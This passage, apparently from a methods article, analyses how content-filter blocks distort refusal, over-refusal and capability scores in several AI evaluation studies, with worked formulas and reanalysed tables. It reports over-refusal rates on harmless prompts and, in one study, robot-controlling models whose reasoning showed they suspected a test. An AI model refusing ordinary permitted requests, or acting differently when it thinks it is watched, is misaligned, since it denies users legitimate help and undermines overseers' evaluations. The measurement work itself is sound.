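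This counting rule can bias a study of whether models follow their own rules. If a model says that it always refuses a type of request, and Azure blocks the request, the study counts the model as consistent even though it might not have refused on its own. Of the four models, o4-mini had the highest consistency score, 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.55 for the others. It also had a 100% refusal rate on a collection of prompts that look toxic but are harmless. Blocks could explain part of both results, but Mittal does not report how many there were, which anyone with the raw data could find by counting the flags.

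*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of how safely models control robots, also counted blocked responses as refusals. One part of the study excluded them instead, because a filter had stopped one of the graders. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) excluded blocked responses as a secondary check on its main results.

Few evaluations seem to deliberately count blocks in the denominator of a refusal rate but not in the numerator. This happens more often by accident, when phrase matching doesn't count a block as a refusal. Young and Moody treated one grader's blocked votes in a similar way.

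In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) asked models to label jokes, memes and short videos as harmful or safe, and recorded any blocked or empty response as "harmful". They considered this the unfavourable outcome and called the rule conservative because it kept difficult items in the test.

Counting a block as "harmful" can raise a model's score. In most safety tests, "harmful" describes the model's reply, but here it is the model's verdict on a joke, so a block counts as a correct answer if the joke is harmful. About 86% of the videos are harmful, so most blocks on videos probably improved the model's score. Sharshar and colleagues also report the share of harmful jokes that each model identified, and this rule can only raise that share. A strictly unfavourable rule would have marked every block as a mistake.

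In this case, blocks and empty responses affected between 0.03% and 0.50% of items, depending on the model and format, so the choice of counting rule could have changed overall accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

### How far apart the rules can be

The two most common rules are counting blocks as refusals and dropping them. To find the gap between them, put both rates over the same denominator, N(N − b):

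(r + b)/N − r/(N − b) = [(r + b)(N − b) − rN] / [N(N − b)]

The top of the fraction simplifies to b(N − b − r). Since N − b − r is the number of compliant answers, c, the gap is

(b/N) × c/(N − b)

The bias equals the block rate multiplied by the compliance rate among answered requests. In the run of 100 prompts, this is 20% × 50%, or 10 percentage points, which matches the difference between 60% and 50%.

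By the same method, the gap between dropping blocks and keeping them only in the denominator is the block rate multiplied by the refusal rate among answered requests. The two gaps add up to the block rate, so for a single run, the refusal rates under any two of these rules differ by at most the block rate. If the block rate is 1%, the choice of rule changes the overall refusal rate by at most one percentage point, although it could change the rate for a small subgroup by much more.

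The gap between the two rules grows with the compliance rate, so the choice of rule matters more in tests on harmless prompts. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of requests in each of two tests. In the first, the prompts are harmful and the model complies with 10% of those it receives, so the two rules give compliance rates that differ by 0.5 percentage points. In the second, the prompts are harmless and the model complies with 96% of those it receives, so the rates differ by 4.8 points. The over-refusal rate in the second test is 4% if the evaluator drops the blocked requests and 8.8% if the evaluator counts them as refusals.

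The relative change also matters for an attack success rate. Dropping b blocked responses from N requests multiplies the rate by N/(N − b), whatever the rate was. If the filter blocks a fifth of requests, the answered-only rate is 25% higher than the all-requests rate. If it blocks half, the answered-only rate is twice as high. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successful attacks a reader would expect, even though it is only one percentage point.

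### Which way each rule pushes the result

Counting blocks as refusals is roughly right for a system score. Estimating how the model would behave without the filters is harder, and the table shows the direction of the error in that estimate.

| Rule | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Count a block as a refusal | Refusal rate too high, so the model looks safer than it is | Over-refusal rate too high, so the model looks more restrictive than it is |
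| Drop the block | Could be too high or too low | Could be too high or too low |
| Keep the block in the denominator only | Refusal rate too low, so the model looks less safe than it is | Over-refusal rate too low, so the model looks less restrictive than it is |
| Count a block as the unfavourable outcome | Compliance rate too high, so the model looks less safe than it is | Over-refusal rate too high, so the model looks more restrictive than it is |

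"Too high" and "too low" describe the worst case. Without the filter, the model might have refused anywhere from none to all of the blocked prompts, and the rate is correct at one of those extremes.

A company could make its results look better by counting blocks as refusals on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. Each choice is easy to defend separately, since a blocked attacker gets no help and an empty reply is not literally a refusal. Readers can catch this by checking whether an evaluation applies the same rule to both sets of prompts.

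### BioDisclose under different rules

Zhu and colleagues reported their blocked responses in enough detail for a reader to try several counting rules. They tested five models on 480 prompts that ask for help with dangerous or unethical biomedical work. The prompts cover 24 scenarios and frame the request as a role-play, an academic text, a historical reconstruction or a list of smaller questions. An automated grader rated each reply on a four-level scale: refusal, general concepts, detailed technical information or a complete workflow. The main result is the share of prompts that reached either of the top two levels.

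Zhu and colleagues used the companies' own APIs with the usual safeguards on. Only GPT-5.6 Sol had blocked requests, 93 out of 480 (19.4%). In the main results, they gave these the lowest level, the same as a refusal, because the user received no biomedical information. They then repeated the calculation on the other 387 requests.

| Sol's reply contained at least | All 480 requests | 387 answered requests |
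|---|---|---|
| General concepts | 26.5% | 32.8% |
| Detailed information | 21.5% | 26.6% |
| A complete workflow | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Both columns have 103 detailed disclosures, and only the denominator changes. The formula gives the same gap of about five points, using a block rate of 19.4% and a disclosure rate of 26.6% among answered requests.

Neither figure measures how often Sol would disclose details without OpenAI's filters. Worst-case bounds give a range for that rate by assuming first that none of the blocked requests would have led to a detailed disclosure, then that all of them would have. Saffari and Pierri did the same for the blocked videos in their TikTok audit. Here, the total would stay at 103 if none of the 93 blocked requests had led to a detailed disclosure and rise to 196 if all of them had. The rate without filters is therefore between 103/480 and 196/480, or 21.5% and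 40.8%. The width of this range always equals the block rate.

| Blocked requests that would have led to detailed disclosure | Sol's disclosure rate without filters |
|---|---|
| None | 21.5% |
| 26.6%, the same as for answered requests | 26.6% |
| 50% | 31.1% |
| 78.5% (73 requests) | 36.7% |
| All | 40.8% |

Zhu and colleagues report the rates of 21.5% and 26.6%. The bounds and the other rows do not appear in their paper but follow from its counts by simple arithmetic.

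The bounds assume that removing the filter would change the results of only the 93 blocked requests, not the other 387. This is reasonable if the filter only lets requests through or stops them, but wrong if it also cut short some of the replies that the researchers graded. The bounds also assume that the grader's labels are correct. Two people checked a sample of 250 replies from all five models and found that about 85% of the replies the grader had marked as detailed disclosures were detailed disclosures, and that the grader had missed about 9% of the actual detailed disclosures.

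#### Whether Sol or Gemini discloses more

Gemini 3.1 Pro had no blocks and disclosed details in 176 of 480 cases, or 36.7%. Sol disclosed less as deployed, but Gemini's rate falls within Sol's range of 21.5% to 40.8%, so it is unclear from these data which underlying model would disclose more without filters. Sol's rate would be higher than Gemini's if more than 73 of Sol's 93 blocked requests had led to disclosure.

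That would require a disclosure rate of over 78% on the blocked requests, about three times the rate on the answered ones. Such a high rate seems unlikely if OpenAI's filter mostly stopped blatant prompts that Sol would have refused anyway, but more plausible if it stopped replies in which Sol had started to give details. Zhu and colleagues describe the blocks as happening before generation, which makes the first case more likely. Gemini therefore probably discloses more, but the published counts are not enough to prove it.

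Sol's rank among the four models is the same however its blocked responses are counted. Its lowest possible rate is above Claude Sonnet 5's 9.2%, and its highest is below DeepSeek V4 Pro's 49.2% and Qwen 3.7 Max's 64.0%.

Sol's answered-only rate of 26.6% and Gemini's rate of 36.7% cover different prompts, so comparing them would not solve the problem. Comparing both models on the 387 prompts that Sol answered would be fairer. If Gemini disclosed details more often on the blocked prompts than on the others, its rate on those 387 would be lower than 36.7%. Even this comparison would leave out the requests that OpenAI considered most dangerous.

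The usual confidence intervals do not include this uncertainty. Sol's estimated rate was 15.2 points lower than Gemini's, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 25.6 points. The interval accounts for how results might vary with a different set of scenarios, but it was calculated as if every block were certainly a non-disclosure. Dropping the blocks shrinks the difference to about 10 points. If the interval moved by the same amount, its lower end would be about zero, and the evidence that Gemini discloses more would become borderline. This is a rough estimate, since dropping prompts would also change the interval's width.

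Results for single topics can be much less certain than the overall rate. Sol gave no detailed disclosures on the 80 prompts about pathogens. It may have refused them all, or the filter may have blocked them all, since there were 93 blocks in total. If only that total is known, the worst-case range for Sol's disclosure rate on pathogens is 0% to 100%.

### When it is safe to drop blocks

Dropping blocks assumes that the answered requests are a fair sample of all the requests. The size of the error, if they are not, is

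block rate × (rate among answered requests − rate that blocked requests would have had)

In the earlier example, the model's true attack success rate was 30%, but excluding the blocked prompts gave 5%. The filters had blocked 40 of the 100 prompts, and 27 of those 40 (67.5%) would otherwise have received harmful answers. The error is 40% × (5% − 67.5%), or −25 percentage points.

The error disappears only if the two rates in the brackets are equal. This happens if the blocks are unrelated to what the model would have said, which statisticians call "missing completely at random". Some technical failures come close, since an overloaded server usually rejects requests regardless of their content. An account suspension partway through a test might also come close if the evaluator sent the prompts in random order, because the lost prompts would then be a random sample of the whole set.

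Content filters do not block at random, so leaving blocked cases out of the count can bias the refusal rate. An input classifier tends to stop the most blatant prompts, which the model would often have refused, so leaving them out makes the refusal rate too low. An output filter stops replies that contain harmful details, which are mostly cases where the model complied, so leaving those out makes the rate too high. If a service has both kinds of filter, the errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

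#### Correcting for the topic

Sometimes the blocks depend on something the evaluator can see, such as the topic, but are otherwise unrelated to what the model would have written. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the blocks are not random overall. The evaluator can correct for it by calculating a rate for each topic and weighting the topics by their share of the original prompts.

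Suppose a test has 50 biology prompts and 50 history prompts, and the filter blocks 40 of the biology prompts. The model refuses 8 of the 10 remaining biology prompts and 10 of the 50 history prompts. Excluding the blocked prompts gives 18 refusals out of 60, or 30%. But the refusal rates are 80% for biology and 20% for history, so a test with equal numbers of each should give 50%.

This correction relies heavily on the ten biology prompts that got through the filter. If they got through because they were the mildest, the model would probably have refused a larger share of the other 40, and the corrected figure of 50% would still be too low.

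When blocking depends on the reply itself, as with an output filter, weighting by topic cannot fully correct the result. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Without outside information about the blocked replies, the evaluator can only give upper and lower bounds for the correct result.

#### Blocks that clustered around bleach

Alt's robot study shows how selective a filter can be. It gives models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden danger. In one task, the operator asks the robot to make a buffer solution, but the laboratory's records show that the two bottles contain bleach and hydrochloric acid, which produce chlorine gas when mixed. The tasks range from questions in a chat to moving a simulated robot arm. Each task also has a harmless version, and most have a version with a safe way to do the job.

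In the settings where the model answers once before any operator reply, the filter blocked 32 of 1,280 first answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, or 2.5%. But 27 of those blocks came from the buffer task, where the filter blocked 22.5% of first answers. It blocked 0.4% in the other ten tasks combined.

Alt's totals imply that, when the model had to write out a complete plan of robot commands for the buffer task, the filter blocked the first answer in every case with bleach on the bench and in none without it. Of the 32 blocks, 25 came from the complete-plan setting and 27 from the buffer task, so at least 20 came from both. Only 20 of the buffer-task cases in that setting had bleach on the bench. The other ten were harmless versions, and Fable 5.2 completed all of them.

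If an evaluator dropped these blocks, Fable 5.2 would have no first answers left for planning the dangerous version of this task, and its average for first answers on dangerous plans would cover at most ten tasks instead of eleven. Counting the blocks as refusals keeps the task in the average but may give Fable 5.2 too much credit. Alt describes the blocked plans as ones that would mix bleach and acid, which means the filter prevented the danger without the model refusing.

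The same clustering appeared when Fable 5.2 controlled the robot step by step. A filter interrupted it in 42 of 340 laboratory cases. All 42 were among the 120 cases from the buffer task and another task involving bleach and acid.

#### Checking the dropped cases with a second grader

Usually nobody can check what the dropped cases would have shown, but Alt's study allows such a check for one of its graders. The study used language models to check the robot controllers' reasoning for signs that the controllers suspected a test. One grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, returned no label for 1,779 pieces of reasoning, all but eight of them because its provider's filter had blocked the request. A second grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, given the same instructions, labelled all the reasoning from the dangerous tasks.

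| Reasoning from dangerous tasks | Number | Suspected a test, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 returned a label | 2,326 | 353 (15.2%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 returned no label | 436 | 110 (25.2%) |
| Total | 2,762 | 463 (16.8%) |

The last two percentages in the table follow from the published counts. The cases that Sonnet 5.5 did not label were much more likely to show suspicion, so dropping them lowers the overall rate by 1.6 points.

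Most of this difference comes from one model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suspected a test more often than any other model, at 42% according to Gemini, and also accounted for 173 of the 436 missing labels. If each model's missing cases had shown suspicion at its average rate, about 98 of them would have done so, close to the actual 110. Reporting results separately for each model would therefore remove most of the bias, but an evaluator without a second grader could not tell how much remained.

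### Differences between groups that disappear when refusals are dropped

Dropping blocked responses can also hide unequal treatment. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in bias audits, which often remove refusals before measuring how biased the remaining text is. The paper covers refusals by the models themselves rather than blocks by a provider's filter, but dropping either has the same effect on the calculation.

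The researchers gave three small open-weight models prompts about American and North Korean people. Most of the prompts described the person's mental health. One set asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what to do in situations such as a request for housing assistance. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1.

| Set of prompts | Refused, American | Refused, North Korean | North Korean replies left to score |
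|---|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 20 of 60 | 43 of 60 | 17 |
| What to do | 33 of 60 | 58 of 60 | 2 |

Llama refused the North Korean prompts about twice as often as the American ones, but an audit that drops refusals would not measure this difference. In the second set, dropping them would leave only two replies for assessing Llama's treatment of North Koreans.

Including the refusals in the scores did not correct the evaluation. The researchers used seven automated measures of bias to compare results for North Korean and American prompts. On the first set, the North Korean score on one word-list measure was 2.16 times the American score when only answers were counted, but 1.95 times when refusals were included. A polite refusal contains few words associated with bias, so refusing more North Korean prompts made the model look less biased against North Koreans.

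Another word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the problem only because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. Including refusals raised the HurtLex ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, but without the entry for "can", the ratio was 0.77.

Small choices in how refusals were found also mattered. An early version of the search missed 20 refusals to North Korean prompts because the responses used a curly apostrophe in "can't". Without those 20, the North Korean refusal rate in the second set would have come out at 1.15 times the American rate instead of the correct 1.76.

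A blocked request that produces an empty string would cause the same problem. An empty string contains no offensive words, so under a word-list measure the group with the most blocks may appear to be treated best. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias in the answers. It makes sense to report block rates too, because a single score can't show both how a model writes about people and how often they get no answer.

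### How retries change the block rate

All four rules assume that the evaluator knows how many requests the filter blocked. If a script retries blocked requests and saves only the last result, the recorded number will be too low.

Suppose the filter blocks each attempt with a probability of 0.6, independently of earlier attempts. A request appears as blocked in the final data only if the filter blocks every attempt. With three attempts, the recorded block rate is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

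| Attempts allowed | Recorded block rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 21.6% |
| 5 | 7.8% |

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. A filter that always blocks the same 60% of prompts would still have a recorded block rate of 60% after five attempts. Real filters can fall somewhere in between. The one in front of Kimi K3 blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting two through, so retrying the next day might have gotten many more responses than retrying immediately. A recorded rate of 21.6% could therefore come from a filter that blocks most attempts or from one that blocks the same fifth or so of prompts every time.

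Retries can also change what the model appears to do. For example, a model might refuse a harmful prompt half the time and give a harmful answer the other half, while an output filter blocks 90% of the harmful answers and none of the refusals.

| Final result | One attempt | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 45% | 9.1% |
| Model-written refusal | 50% | 82.6% |
| Harmful answer | 5% | 8.3% |

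With one attempt, the refusal rate is 50% if the evaluator keeps the blocks in the denominator, which happens to be the model's true rate. With three attempts, it rises to 82.6%, although neither the model nor the filter has changed. More attempts would bring it closer to 90.9%, the rate the evaluator would get by dropping the blocks after one attempt. Retrying a prompt until a response gets through therefore has the same effect as dropping its blocks, but takes more time and money.

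The attack success rate also rises, from 5% to 8.3%. The higher figure may be the right one for an attacker who can try three times, but it should not go in the same table as another model's result from one attempt.

Retrying technical failures is less of a problem. Alt retried a robot-control step only if the model had reached its token limit without giving a command, and doubled the limit each time, up to 64,000 tokens. These retries correct a setting that the evaluator chose, but they could still cause bias if the model tends to reason longer about dangerous tasks.

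Repeated requests can affect results even when they are part of the study's design. Mittal asked each model to state its rules three times per category and kept the longest response that was not an error. If blocks counted as errors in this step, a filter that blocked each attempt independently with 60% probability would leave only 21.6% of categories without a stated rule. To test behaviour, Mittal also collected three responses per prompt, but used the most common label and counted blocks as refusals. The same filter would produce a refusal rate of 64.8%, even if the model complied with every request that reached it.

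## How much blocks have changed published results

Four preprints from the second half of 2026 recorded their blocks in enough detail for readers to recalculate the results under different rules for counting them. In three, changing the rule can move a model from at or near the bottom of a ranking to well into the upper half, while in the fourth it changes no ranks. These preprints can't show how common either outcome is, because nobody can recalculate a study that didn't count its blocks.

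### Half of Claude Opus 5's refusals

The fullest record is in an appendix to Jordan's study of six models and 7,664 prompts. Jordan used stop reasons, error codes and block reasons from the APIs to separate blocks from model-written refusals. Filters stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790.

The last three columns below are arithmetic from Jordan's counts.

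| Model | Blocks | Model-written refusals | Refusal rate, blocks in denominator only | Refusal rate, blocks dropped | Refusal rate, blocks counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 1,990 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 1,599 | 20.9% | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 1,344 | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 146 | 1,029 | 13.4% | 13.7% | 15.3% |
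| Gemini 3 Flash | 19 | 928 | 12.1% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 794 | 790 | 10.3% | 11.5% | 20.7% |

Opus 5 has the lowest refusal rate of the six models if only its own refusals count, and the third highest if blocks count too. It would have the second highest if 16 more prompts had ended in a block or a refusal. Counting blocks changes no other model's rate by more than two percentage points.

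Jordan writes that half of Opus 5's refusals "never reached the model at all". The proportion is correct, but the evidence doesn't show that none of those requests reached the model. Jordan also describes the classifier as stopping requests "before or during generation", and a request stopped during generation has already reached the model.

The paper calculates rates in more than one way. The 11.5% that Jordan compares with phrase matching is 790 refusals out of the 6,870 prompts that got through, so it excludes blocked prompts. The rates for each collection include blocked prompts in the denominator, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11.5%.

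#### Which prompts the filter stopped

Of the 794 blocks, 517 were on prompts that the collections label as harmless, 142 on controversial prompts and 135 on harmful ones. Harmless prompts account for most of the blocks mainly because there are almost ten times as many of them as harmful ones. The filter stopped 8.7% of the harmless prompts, 12.4% of the controversial ones and 22.5% of the harmful ones. A harmful prompt was therefore only about two and a half times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one, although some of the "harmless" prompts may be closer to harmful than their label suggests.

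The effect on Opus 5's refusal rate varies widely between collections. The last two columns are calculated from rounded percentages, so the final digit may be slightly off.

| Collection | Type of prompt | Blocked | Model-written refusals | Refusal rate, blocks dropped | Refusal rate, blocks counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKTest | Harmless | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| EVOREFUSE | Harmless | 10.1% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 12.4% |
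| FalseReject | Harmless | 13.0% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 28.6% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 23.6% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful | 16.3% | 80.8% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 34.6% | 59.7% | 91.2% | 94.2% |

On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts that look unsafe, Opus 5 wrote the fewest refusals of the six models, at 6.2%. Excluding blocked responses makes its refusal rate the second lowest, just above Gemini 3 Flash's. Counting them as refusals makes its rate the third highest, behind Claude Haiku 4.5 at 32.8% and GPT-5 mini at 25.9%.

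Opus 5 comes third even if all of the other models' blocks were on OR-Bench-Hard. Jordan gives block rates by collection only for Opus 5, so the actual number for the other models is unknown. If all 146 of Sol's blocks were on OR-Bench-Hard, its rate would rise from 9.9% to 21.0%. If all 41 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were, its rate would rise from 19.3% to 22.4%. Both are below Opus 5's 23.6%.

The same check is less conclusive for EVOREFUSE and FalseReject. On EVOREFUSE, counting blocks moves Opus 5 from the lowest rate of the six to the highest, unless about 40 of Sol's blocks were on EVOREFUSE. On FalseReject, counting blocks would move Opus 5 from second lowest to third highest, but 20 blocks for Gemini 3.1 Pro would be enough to change that ranking.

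The largest change in a single score was on HarmBench. Only 11 of the 191 prompts got past both the filter and Opus 5, and those 11 may not all have obtained harmful content, because they include any partial answers and any replies on which the two graders disagreed. But counting only the refusals written by the model gives Opus 5 a score of 59.7%, which makes it look like the worst of the six models at refusing harmful requests. The next lowest score, Sol's 71.2%, may be misleading in the same way, since an unknown number of Sol's 146 blocks were on HarmBench.

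#### How far to trust these figures

This is one author's work, with one sample per prompt. It describes the six models as their providers ran them in August 2026. Only one of them has a fixed version, so repeating the tests could give different results.

Sampling each prompt once is a smaller problem for refusals than for blocks. Jordan took the prompts that each model had refused, except the harmful ones, and sent them four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the prompts with enough agreed labels got a mixture of refusals and answers, so most refusals were stable. For Opus 5, this second round covered 354 prompts, exactly the number of model-written refusals outside the harmful collections, so it did not include the blocked prompts. It is unknown how many of the 794 blocks would happen again, and Moonshot's inconsistent treatment of identical requests is a reason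 not to assume that they all would.

### Ten blocks in 13,500 runs

In *DEPUTYBENCH*, Zhao and Lin (2026) found that blocks had almost no effect. They tested 12 models as office agents in simulated companies, where the agents could approve payments, change access rights or export customer records. Each suspicious task also has a legitimate version. In one pair, a supervisor asks the agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The usual limit is 100,000, but a notice in the company's files lowers it to 50,000. The notice is already in force in the suspicious version and takes effect later in the legitimate one. The safety score is the share of suspicious runs in which the agent does nothing prohibited.

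Providers' filters ended ten of the 13,500 runs, all of them on suspicious tasks. Four were runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, three of Gemini 4, two of Claude Opus 5.5 and one of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhao and Lin counted these runs as safe, because a company using the models would also find that the agent had stopped. When they recalculated the scores without these runs, Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.8% to 93.7%, Opus 5.5 from 96.3% to 96.2%, and no model changed rank.

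Even if every blocked run had ended in a prohibited action, the order of all 12 models would be the same. Gemini 4 would fall from 98.2% to 97.7%, and Sonnet 5.5 would fall to 93.0%.

The tasks probably explain why there were so few blocks. Nine of the ten blocks came at the first call to the model, before the agent had used any tools. At that point most of the requests look like ordinary office work, and the facts that make them wrong are still in the company's records, where a filter can't check them.

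Eight of the ten blocks were on a single task in the group about leaking secrets. Filters blocked all three attempts by each of Gemini 4 and Sonnet 5.5, so the study has no evidence of how either model would have handled it. The test has 187 suspicious tasks, so this gap barely affects the average.

Missing user replies mattered much more than blocked responses. In 174 runs of legitimate tasks, the agent asked the user for verification and got an empty reply because Zhao and Lin had not prepared one. They excluded these runs. Counting them as failures would lower a model's completion rate by up to 9.1 percentage points.

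The safety scores have larger sources of error than the ten blocks. The automated scorer missed 12 of 170 harmful actions and wrongly flagged five of 114 harmless ones in a set of constructed test cases. The tasks are synthetic and in English, and the data are not yet public. Zhao and Lin reached the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through a single type of interface, and another type might have produced more or fewer blocks.

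### When blocks change a ranking

Whether a counting rule can reorder two models depends on how much their block rates differ and how far apart they were to begin with. Let w be the share of all prompts to which a model writes a refusal, and β its block rate. Counting blocks as refusals raises the refusal rate from w to w + β. If model A starts below model B, it overtakes B only if

β_A − β_B > w_B − w_A

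In Jordan's data, Opus 5 scores 7.2 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro before blocks are counted, but its block rate is 9.8 points higher, so counting blocks toward the score puts it ahead. It also starts 10.6 points below GPT-5 mini, and because its block rate is only 10.4 points higher, it stays just behind.

A filter that blocked the same share of every model's prompts would leave the ranking unchanged, however strict it was. Blocks distort a ranking most when they are concentrated in one or two models. Opus 5 had 79% of the blocks Jordan recorded, while Haiku 4.5, from the same company, had almost none, so the problem can arise even when comparing two Claude models.

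A high block rate doesn't always change the results. In BioDisclose, GPT-5.6 Sol had many blocked responses but kept its rank because no other model's result was close enough to change the order. Even a low block rate can matter when results are close, as they were for France and Sweden in the TikTok audit.

The inequality covers only a switch between two counting rules. Ranking the models as they would behave without filters requires worst-case bounds. Model A is certain to refuse less than model B only if

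w_A + β_A < w_B

Without the filter, Opus 5 would refuse between 6.2% and 23.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts. That range includes the published rates for Gemini 3 Flash, Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it is unclear which of these four models is the most restrictive. Even at 23.6%, Opus 5 would be less restrictive than Haiku 4.5, whose rate is 32.8%.

Blocks are also concentrated in certain kinds of prompt, so a low block rate on one test is weak evidence of a low rate on another. On OKTest and XSTest, two of the older collections of harmless prompts, the filter stopped three of 550 prompts for Opus 5. The same model on the same service had hundreds of blocks on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject. An evaluator who used only OKTest and XSTest could reasonably have decided that blocks were too rare to report.

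### Capability tests with missing answers

Blocks also affect capability tests, which usually count a missing answer as wrong, as the Cybench study did.

Hosted models can block test questions that look harmless. In *Refusal from Gemini with content from this benchmark?*, a user called codelion reported that every Gemini model blocked a question from FRAMES, a public question-answering benchmark, even with all safety settings at "None". The prompt was text from the Wikipedia page on Dwight Schrute, a character in the television comedy *The Office*. This is one person's account, and the post has no explanation from Google. One possible cause is Google's fixed filter against reciting existing sources.

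#### Logic puzzles that never reached the model

In *EnigmaForge*, Eisner (2026) gave 25 models 600 logic puzzles hidden in stacks of invented documents, such as receipts, letters and logbook notes. The model must reconstruct the facts and then take the action the documents' rules require. Eisner scored the facts with F1, which combines the share of the model's stated facts that are correct with the share of the true facts it found. A perfect score is 1.

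Filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of the 600 puzzles, and one more request failed for technical reasons. On the 14 puzzles it answered, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00. Its score over all 600 was 0.023, the lowest of any model.

The last column is arithmetic, assuming that Eisner scored missing answers as zero, which fits the published figures.

| Model | Blocked | Answered | F1 over all 600 | F1 over answered puzzles |
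|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 600 | 0.966 | 0.97 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 550 | 0.906 | 0.99 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 600 | 0.680 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 155 | 445 | 0.669 | 0.90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 206 | 393 | 0.625 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 424 | 0.573 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 585 | 14 | 0.023 | about 0.99 |

Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, ranks ahead of Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in the published results. Counting only answered puzzles puts it last of the five and moves Fable 5.1 from 25th place to roughly level with the leader.

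Neither position is informative, because Fable 5.1 could have scored almost anything from 0.02 to 1.00 if it had answered every puzzle. The 14 answers suggest a high score, especially since several were to some of the hardest puzzles, but 14 puzzles that got past a filter are a poor sample of 600.

Eisner calls the scores of the blocked models lower bounds, but the main results table still sorts all 25 models by their score over 600 puzzles and puts Fable 5.1 last. Eisner also describes the leading models as ranging from 0.57 to 0.97. That range leaves out Fable 5.1, but its lower end is Opus 5's score of 0.573, which is low partly because of 176 blocks.

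The blocks depended on how the puzzle was presented. Filters stopped Opus 5 on all 120 puzzles written in formal notation and on 56 of the 480 written as prose, or about 12%. Eisner designed the test to compare the same puzzle in different forms, but Opus 5 has no results for the formal version.

EnigmaForge has a single author, Eisner, and each model ran in only one configuration. In the text, GPT-6 Sol has the highest rate of correct decisions, at 88%, but in the results table Sol has 75.7% and GPT-6 Astra has 87.6%. Eisner reports how many requests the filters stopped but not which policy category the filters returned, so it is unclear why puzzles about shipping records triggered them.

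#### Simulated computers and the cyber filter

*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as simulators. Each model reads a record of earlier actions and results, for example in a database or a game, and predicts what the system would return after one more action. Running all 20 models on the 1,632 tasks gives 32,640 pairs of model and task, of which 3,786 (11.6%) had no usable response.

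Four Claude models account for 3,696 of the missing responses, all of which were blocked. Anthropic gave cyber content as the reason for 99.4% of the blocks. The researchers couldn't tell what in each task triggered the filter, but the blocks were concentrated in code tasks. Filters blocked Fable 5.1 on 374 of the 526 code tasks and 11 of the 334 games.

The other 90 missing responses were empty or ended in an error. In 86 of them, the model used its entire budget of 65,536 tokens without writing an answer, so these are technical failures.

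Saban and colleagues counted all the missing responses as failures, because a simulator that returns nothing is useless. They also recalculated the four Claude scores without the blocked responses. The last column gives the rank each model would have if its new score went into the published table.

| Model | Blocked | Success over all tasks | Published rank | Success without blocked tasks | Rank without blocked tasks |
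|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 49.6% | 1 | 49.6% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 28.1% | 2 | 28.1% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 675 | 26.4% | 3 | 44.9% | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 668 | 21.6% | 10 | 36.6% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,044 | 15.9% | 13 | 44.2% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1,309 | 7.3% | 18 | 36.8% | 4 |

Blocks also affect the comparison between closed and open-weight models. The 12 closed models solved 23.5% of tasks on average, and the six general-purpose open-weight models solved 15.3%. But the closed models gave no usable response 19.3% of the time, almost entirely because of the Claude blocks. Excluding the missing responses would raise the closed models' success rate to about 29% and widen the gap from 8 points to 14.

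Some findings held up despite the blocks. Saban and colleagues compared tasks testing the same skill and found that models scored 25.1 points lower when the answer depended on something that had happened more than 40 turns earlier. When they repeated the comparison without the four Claude models, the drop was 26.7 points. A conclusion about what makes tasks difficult can hold up even when the ranking of the models does not, provided that it doesn't rest on the models with many blocks.

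The study sent each model one main request per task. Its grader combined fixed rules with a model from OpenAI, which also makes the top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra. The researchers hid the tested model's name from the grader, but the grader matched their provisional labels on only 79% of 130 difficult examples.

#### The same upgrade with opposite results

Both capability tests include Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The newer model scored higher than Fable 5 on GlobeBench (21.6% vs. 7.3%) but much lower on EnigmaForge (0.023 vs. 0.625).

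Block rates explain the changes in score much better than changes in skill do, since one update is unlikely to have tripled the model's skill at simulating computers and destroyed its skill at logic puzzles. The block rate fell from 80% to 41% in GlobeBench and rose from 34% to 98% in EnigmaForge. On the requests that got through, the two versions scored almost the same in both tests, though they did not answer the same requests.

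The block rate for Opus 5.5 also varied widely between tests. Filters stopped the model on 41% of GlobeBench tasks but in only two of 1,125 DeputyBench runs, and it answered 591 of the 600 EnigmaForge puzzles.

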